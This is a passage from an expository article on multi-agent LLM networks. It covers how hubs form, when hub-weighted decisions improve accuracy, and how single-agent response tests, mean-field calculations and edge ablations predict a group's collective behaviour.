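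Such preferential attachment favours early arrivals, whether or not they have good evidence, because they have had more time to gain links. But the agents were choosing social contacts, not sources for a question with a right answer. When Papachristou and Yuan used data from a real friendship network, the models gave more weight to shared acquaintances and similarity than to popularity. With data from a company, they often chose managers. So the setting affects whether hubs form and which agents become them.

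Hubs can also form because a task needs one. When the SILO-BENCH agents were looking for a maximum, nearly all of them wrote to the same agent. That hub collected evidence, whereas preferential attachment can produce hubs that mainly broadcast.

Attention can concentrate quickly on a public platform. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 12 days of Moltbook, when 15,083 accounts posted or commented. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. The quarter of posting accounts that arrived first averaged 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the quarter that arrived last. The medians were 21 and 1, so a few heavily upvoted accounts don't explain the whole gap. Price and colleagues caution that late arrivals had less time to collect upvotes, and that early accounts may have had better content or benefited from promotion.

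Collecting and broadcasting were largely separate roles. None of the 20 accounts that ranked highest for commenting on others' posts was among the 20 that ranked highest for attracting comments. One account, Senator_Tommy, received comments from 288 accounts but commented on the posts of only 12. Another, eudaemon_0, did both, receiving comments from 423 accounts and commenting on the posts of 401. Only about 1% of the links between accounts ran in both directions. The true figure is probably higher, because the data leave out replies to comments and include at most 100 comments per post.

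Such visibility may have little influence on what other agents write. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds that Moltbook agents' writing didn't become more similar after they interacted, and that the most central accounts didn't keep their position for long. The study measures language and topics, so it could miss other effects, such as an agent following a link or running code from a popular post.

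### When a hub makes the group more accurate

A hub should have more influence than other agents if it has better evidence. Suppose the hub among the nine investigators runs a test that is right with probability 0.9, while the other eight have ordinary log files. By Bayes' rule, the test result should count as much as about 3.5 log files.

| How the group decides | Probability that it is right |
| :- | :- |
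| Equal votes | 0.88 |
| The hub alone | 0.90 |
| The hub's vote counts as 3.5 | 0.92 |

Giving every agent equal influence makes this group less accurate than its hub alone, but the hub's advantage doesn't justify ignoring the others. The hub should overrule eight colleagues who all disagree with it only if its test is right more than 99.3% of the time.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested hubs that collect reports and decide for the group. Seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined in the first half of 2025. In a star, six agents reported to the hub. In a hierarchy, four agents reported to two supervisors, who reported to one agent at the top. Each report contained a verdict, a stated confidence and a short justification.

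The hub read the reports and reached its own verdict. A formula then combined all the verdicts, weighting each by its stated confidence and multiplying the hub's weight by α and everyone else's by 1 − α. If all seven agents are equally confident and α is 0.75, the hub has a third of the total weight, and the others can overrule it only if at least five of the six disagree with it. The complete graph in the table used the same formula over several rounds.

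| Model | Alone | Star, α = 0 | Star, α = 0.75 | Star, α = 1 | Hierarchy, α = 0.75 | Complete graph, α = 0.75 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 67% | 80% | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 69% | 82% | 77% | 78% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 66% | 80% | 78% | 79% | 83% |

At α = 0.75, the star was more accurate than a single model and about as accurate as the complete graph. It needed one round of reports, while the complete graph took three or four rounds to agree. The hierarchy did slightly worse than the star, which fits the idea that each layer of summaries can lose evidence.

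The best value of α is less certain than it looks from the table. The outer agents in the star saw no other agent's reports, and α affected only how the hub combined verdicts, so the outer agents' accuracy shouldn't have depended on α. Yet for Llama, their accuracy rose from 62% at α = 0 to 80% at α = 0.75. Something else must have varied between the runs, even if only by chance. Comparing the hub with the outer agents in the same runs avoids part of this problem. At α = 0.75, the hub was more accurate than the outer agents by 10 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 5 for GPT-4o, and level with them for Llama.

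Han and colleagues also used one model for the hub and one branch of the group, and a different model for the other branch. The group was right 82% of the time with GPT-4o at the hub and GPT-3.5 in the other branch, but 77% of the time when the models were swapped. The researchers conclude that the hub's competence limits the group, but this is only partly right, because the swap also reduced the number of agents running on the stronger model. The weaker hub also did as well as the average GPT-4o agent in its group, so it evidently gained from the reports it collected.

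In the second arrangement, the GPT-3.5 hub's decision matched 81% of the verdicts from other GPT-3.5 agents and 69% of those from GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate. The researchers interpret this as a bias toward reports from the same model. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hub would agree with its copies more often even if it weighted all reports equally.

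Placing a strong model at the hub can also help agents coordinate. Kaixuan Liu and colleagues had each agent choose a colour different from its neighbours' colours. Two agents ran on a 7B model and the rest on a weaker 1.5B model. Groups of 50 had 10.6 fewer conflicts on average when the strong agents had the most contacts than when they had the fewest. The advantage shrank on networks with less pronounced hubs, and on one such network of 32 agents the result reversed. A strong hub also adds little when the other agents can finish their work without it. In a coding task made up of separate assignments, placing the strong agent at the hub helped in one run and hurt in another.

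## Predicting a group's behaviour from tests of single agents

An operator can test how an AI agent responds to neighbours before connecting it to any. The operator writes a prompt describing a pattern of neighbours, runs it hundreds of times and records how often the model gives each answer. Changing one detail of the prompt and repeating the test isolates the effect of that detail. Researchers can rarely do this with people, who remember earlier questions and may behave differently outside the laboratory. The operator can then use the single agent's responses to calculate a prediction of the whole network's behaviour, and check it by running the whole network.

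### One agent's response to its contacts

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how likely an agent is to share a post when m of the k accounts it follows have shared it. They used one small open model, Mistral 7B, and four political posts. They prompted the model to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, and gave it the post, m and k. They repeated each question 200 times, for 147 values of k up to 155.

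The response depended on both m and k, not only on the fraction m/k. The model shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but 20–94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of them had. An agent with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18, a larger number but a much smaller fraction.

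The choice of post made the most difference for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post supporting gun rights, the model shared it 82% of the time. In the same situation, it shared each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

### From one agent to a thousand

In the network, an agent reconsiders the post each time another of its contacts shares it. If f(m, k) is the measured chance of sharing at one such moment, the chance that the agent has shared by the time m contacts have is

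F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

For example, if an agent's chances of sharing at the first three moments are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the probability that it has shared by the third is about 0.57.

A mean-field calculation then predicts how far the post spreads. It replaces each agent's actual neighbours with average ones, each of which has shared the post with the same probability q. That probability has to be consistent with the agents' own behaviour, so

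q = ρ + (1 − ρ) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(q).

Here ρ is the fraction of agents that share the post at the start, and wₖ is the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent with k contacts. Aₖ(q) is the average of F for such an agent when each of its other k − 1 contacts has shared with probability q. Starting from q = 0 and recalculating until q stops changing gives the point at which the post stops spreading.

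Suppose every agent has three contacts. An agent that shares the post saw it from one contact and exposes the other two. On average, 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 of those two share the gun post, so a few initial sharers can start a chain reaction. For the other posts, the average is at most 0.46, so the chain dies out unless many agents share at the start.

Baumann and Starnini compared these predictions with full simulations of 1,000 agents on two random networks and one network with hubs. The predictions closely matched the final number of sharers and the number of initial sharers needed to reach half the network, though two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. The agreement is partly due to the design. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the measurements covered everything that could affect their decisions.

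### Why an average response fails on networks with hubs

The researchers repeated the calculation with a single response curve for all agents, the average of the measured curves at each fraction m/k. This loses nothing if every agent has the same number of contacts. But on the network with hubs, the average curve predicted that posts would spread widely from almost no initial sharers. In the full simulations, 6–15% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the network.

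Most agents in that network had three to five contacts, while the largest hub had 155. The average curve gave each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had it. Agents with ten or more contacts were 11% of the population but made up 94% of the average. Because these agents respond to a smaller fraction of their contacts, the curve made most agents seem easier to persuade than they were.

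Weighting each curve by the number of agents it describes did not remove the error. A standard correction wouldn't work either, because the direction of the error depends on the post. On the sparsest network, the average curve underestimated how contagious the gun post was and failed to predict its spread to most of the agents. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that the pull of a majority depends on the model and the size of the group, so a response measured in one large group can't be assumed to hold for agents with only a few contacts.

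Measuring every case took about two million queries per post. A team of nine needs only 7,200. Its agents have one to eight contacts, which gives 36 possible pairings of the number of contacts with the number who have shared, when at least one has. Each pairing takes 200 queries.

The experiment shows that a designer can calculate how far a behaviour will spread. It does not show that a designer can calculate whether the group will find the truth, because these posts have no right answer and the agents had no private evidence to pool.

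### How many agents must start out right

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) applied the same approach to questions with right answers. Groups of 32 agents judged claims about climate change. In each of eight rounds, every agent wrote a short message defending its current answer, read messages from some of the others and answered again. Software limited how many other agents' messages each one read, as in the experiments on attention width. Fukushima calls this limit the agent's message capacity.

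From 31,824 queries to single agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, Fukushima estimated a response rule. For an agent that doesn't see its own previous answer, the rule is

log-odds of the right answer = h + (a × right messages − b × wrong messages) / (1 + 0.9k),

where k is the number of messages the agent reads and a and b are the weights of right and wrong messages. The term h is the agent's leaning before it reads any messages, which depends on how the claim is worded. The division makes each message count for less as the inbox grows.

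This rule determines how many agents must start out right for the group to end up right. Suppose each agent reads messages from five others, and each message moves the reader's log-odds by 0.8 toward the answer the message supports. A mean-field calculation takes the fraction of agents that are right in one round and gives the fraction expected in the next.

| Leaning h | Chance of being right before reading | Fraction that must start right |
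| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 0.50 | More than 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | More than about 0.78 |
| −1 | 0.27 | No fraction is enough |

With a leaning of −0.5, a group that is 70% right should be 68% right in the next round, and it keeps declining until almost everyone is wrong. A group that is 85% right instead improves until slightly more than 90% are right. The tipping point is the starting fraction that separates these two outcomes.

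Before running any groups, Fukushima used the average leaning on 17 claims to predict that wrong consensus would become impossible if agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31, however few agents started out right. The prediction failed in 1,414 runs. Even when 75% of the agents started out right, the right answer won in only 28–45% of runs.

The prediction differed from the results mainly because agents leaned less toward the right answer on the four claims that the groups discussed than they did on average across the 17 claims. When Fukushima used the leaning for each claim with the same message weights, the rule reproduced the results well. The prediction also described where groups would eventually settle, but the runs stopped after eight rounds, before some groups had settled.

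The model tended to agree with whatever a claim asserted. The four original claims were false, and in every condition compared, an average of at most 43% of agents ended up right. When Fukushima reworded the claims as their negations, so that agreeing was correct, at least 98% of agents ended up right.

Predictions for a second small model, Qwen3 8B, worked much better. Fukushima measured the leaning on each of eight claims and tested groups at two message capacities. In 15 of the 16 conditions, the calculation correctly predicted whether the group would always end up right, always end up wrong or depend on its starting point. In the 11 conditions where groups had a measured tipping point, the prediction was off by 0.04 on average. Fukushima calculated the final predictions after the groups had run, but used only data from single agents.

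### Larger groups and newer models

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on about 10,000 groups, but estimated it from the groups' own behaviour. Most groups had 32 agents running on one of four small models, and each link was labelled friendly or unfriendly. On new questions and graphs, the rule predicted an agent's next answer with 75–86% accuracy, on a measure where always predicting no change scores 50%. A rule that used the average opinion of the whole group instead of each agent's actual contacts scored 54–73%.

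The approach also worked for a mixed group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half running DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rule was 80–82% accurate when predicting the next round and 67–70% accurate when predicting all eight rounds from the opening answers.

El and colleagues conclude that groups became more accurate because agents with the right answer influence others more than agents with the wrong answer do. But Fukushima reanalysed their data and found that right and wrong messages had about the same weight in all four small models. If so, the improvement comes from agents' own leanings, and the same groups could do badly on questions where those leanings are wrong.

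### Whether networked language models average

If language models followed naive averaging, a designer could calculate a hub's influence from the graph alone. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, and the prompts told them how much weight to give themselves and their neighbours.

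Averaging predicted how fast the agents agreed. In theory, the number of rounds in which disagreement halves is about

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|),

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights. It is usually closer to zero in better-connected networks. If it is 0.9, disagreement should halve about every 6.6 rounds. The measured times closely matched this formula.

But averaging did not predict what the agents agreed on. When Yazici and colleagues sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the influence weights predicted the right category 32% of the time, about the same as guessing. Groups tended to drift against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side.

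Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found that the missing element is a pull toward an opinion that depends on the model and the topic. Adding it to the standard equations reduced the error in predicting a group's average opinion by up to 88%. In its simplest form, the new rule is

next beliefs = (1 − c) × (averages of the beliefs seen) + c × (the model's own opinion).

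The pull acts like a stubborn agent that everyone observes. Even if c is only 0.05, the group's initial beliefs make up less than 2% of its beliefs after 80 rounds. A hub's initial signal fades along with the rest, so the shared model ends up with more influence than any hub.

Some groups do average their members' opinions. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss a fictional person, about whom the models had no opinion from training. The prompt told the agents to combine others' messages with their own views. Averaging described DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly but Mistral Large agents poorly. This test was easier than the one by Yazici and colleagues, who fixed the weights in advance, because He, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to each discussion after it had finished.

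### Removing one connection

A designer with a working system can estimate an arrow's influence by blocking it and running the system again. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define an arrow's contribution as

(score with the arrow) − (score without it).

Scores can be too coarse to show small effects, so the researchers also measured whether removing the arrow makes the final answer vary more across five runs. For a graph with 20 arrows, that takes 105 runs per question, five for the original graph and five for each removal. To avoid repeating these runs in use, they trained a small program to predict which arrows to keep. On graphs from four design systems, it cut the text that agents processed by 20–26% and raised average accuracy by 0.4–1.1 percentage points, but accuracy fell in seven of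 the 24 combinations of design system and task.

Removing arrows one at a time can hide the value of duplicated evidence. If two agents pass on the same clue, removing either arrow changes nothing, so both seem useless, even though removing both could make the answer wrong.

Removing a message also mixes the effect of its content with the effect of receiving any message. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) separates the two effects by giving the receiver the original message, no message, or a neutral one in the same format. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) substitutes a message from a different question. If the answer stays the same after such a swap, the content had little effect.

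*AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear model to logs of past runs and uses it to estimate, without new runs, how an intermediate input affects the final output. The estimate depends on the linear model being a good approximation.

### A procedure for designers

These methods combine into a test that a designer can carry out before deploying a team:

1. Vary one neighbour's message. Use the full prompt and the kind of question that the team will face, and compare the original message with its opposite, a neutral message and none.
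2. Estimate the response. Repeat each case, and cover every number of sources that agents will have. With 200 yes-or-no answers, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points.
3. Calculate influence on the intended graph. For a small team, simulate each agent by drawing answers at random from its measured response, for as many rounds as the team will run.
4. Run the real team and compare. El and colleagues found that identical groups often ended differently, so one run is not enough.

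Suppose the hub of the nine-agent star gives an opinion, hears from the other eight and then decides. Tests of single agents show that reversing the hub's opening opinion changes each outer agent's chance of saying yes by 30 percentage points, and reversing one outer agent's report changes the hub's chance of deciding yes by 5 points. If these effects simply add up, the hub's opening opinion moves its own final decision by 8 × 0.3 × 5 = 12 points through the others' replies alone. That is more than twice the effect of any outer agent's report. The designer can remove this feedback by having the outer agents report first.

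Mixed teams need a separate measurement for each pairing of models. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested seven open models in pairs and found that influence depended more on the listener than on the speaker. Llama 70B was 13–27% more susceptible to other models than to copies of itself, while the reverse was true of gpt-oss-20b, which was more susceptible to its own copies. Consistency alone didn't protect a model from influence, since Gemma 27B was the most easily swayed even though it gave the same answer every time on 99.95% of the sarcasm questions.

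### What breaks the prediction

An agent with memory responds to its history as well as its current messages. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) tracks the fraction of agents with each possible memory, assuming that any agent can meet any other. On a fixed graph, however, the same neighbours meet repeatedly and their memories become correlated. In the word game that Passaro and colleagues simulated, GPT-4o populations of 10,000 always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had four fixed contacts, the outcome was "he" 95% of the time. Such reversals occurred in only two of 42 combinations of model and word pair.

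Changing the model, prompt or question also requires new measurements. Fukushima chose the 17 claims because the model had only a weak leaning on them when given a short prompt. Adding a persona and an inbox to the prompt made many of those leanings much stronger.

Messages richer than a vote are harder to summarise in a response function, because two messages that support the same answer can carry different arguments, and the content of messages can change during a discussion. When most agents started with the right answer, Fukushima's groups usually ended up 5–17 percentage points more accurate than the rule predicted, possibly because messages supporting the right answer became slightly more persuasive in later rounds.

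In a hidden-profile task, the designer can test whether a clue reaches the agent that needs it by changing the clue in one agent's private evidence and measuring how often the group's final answer changes. Counting votes can't show whether the clue reached that agent.
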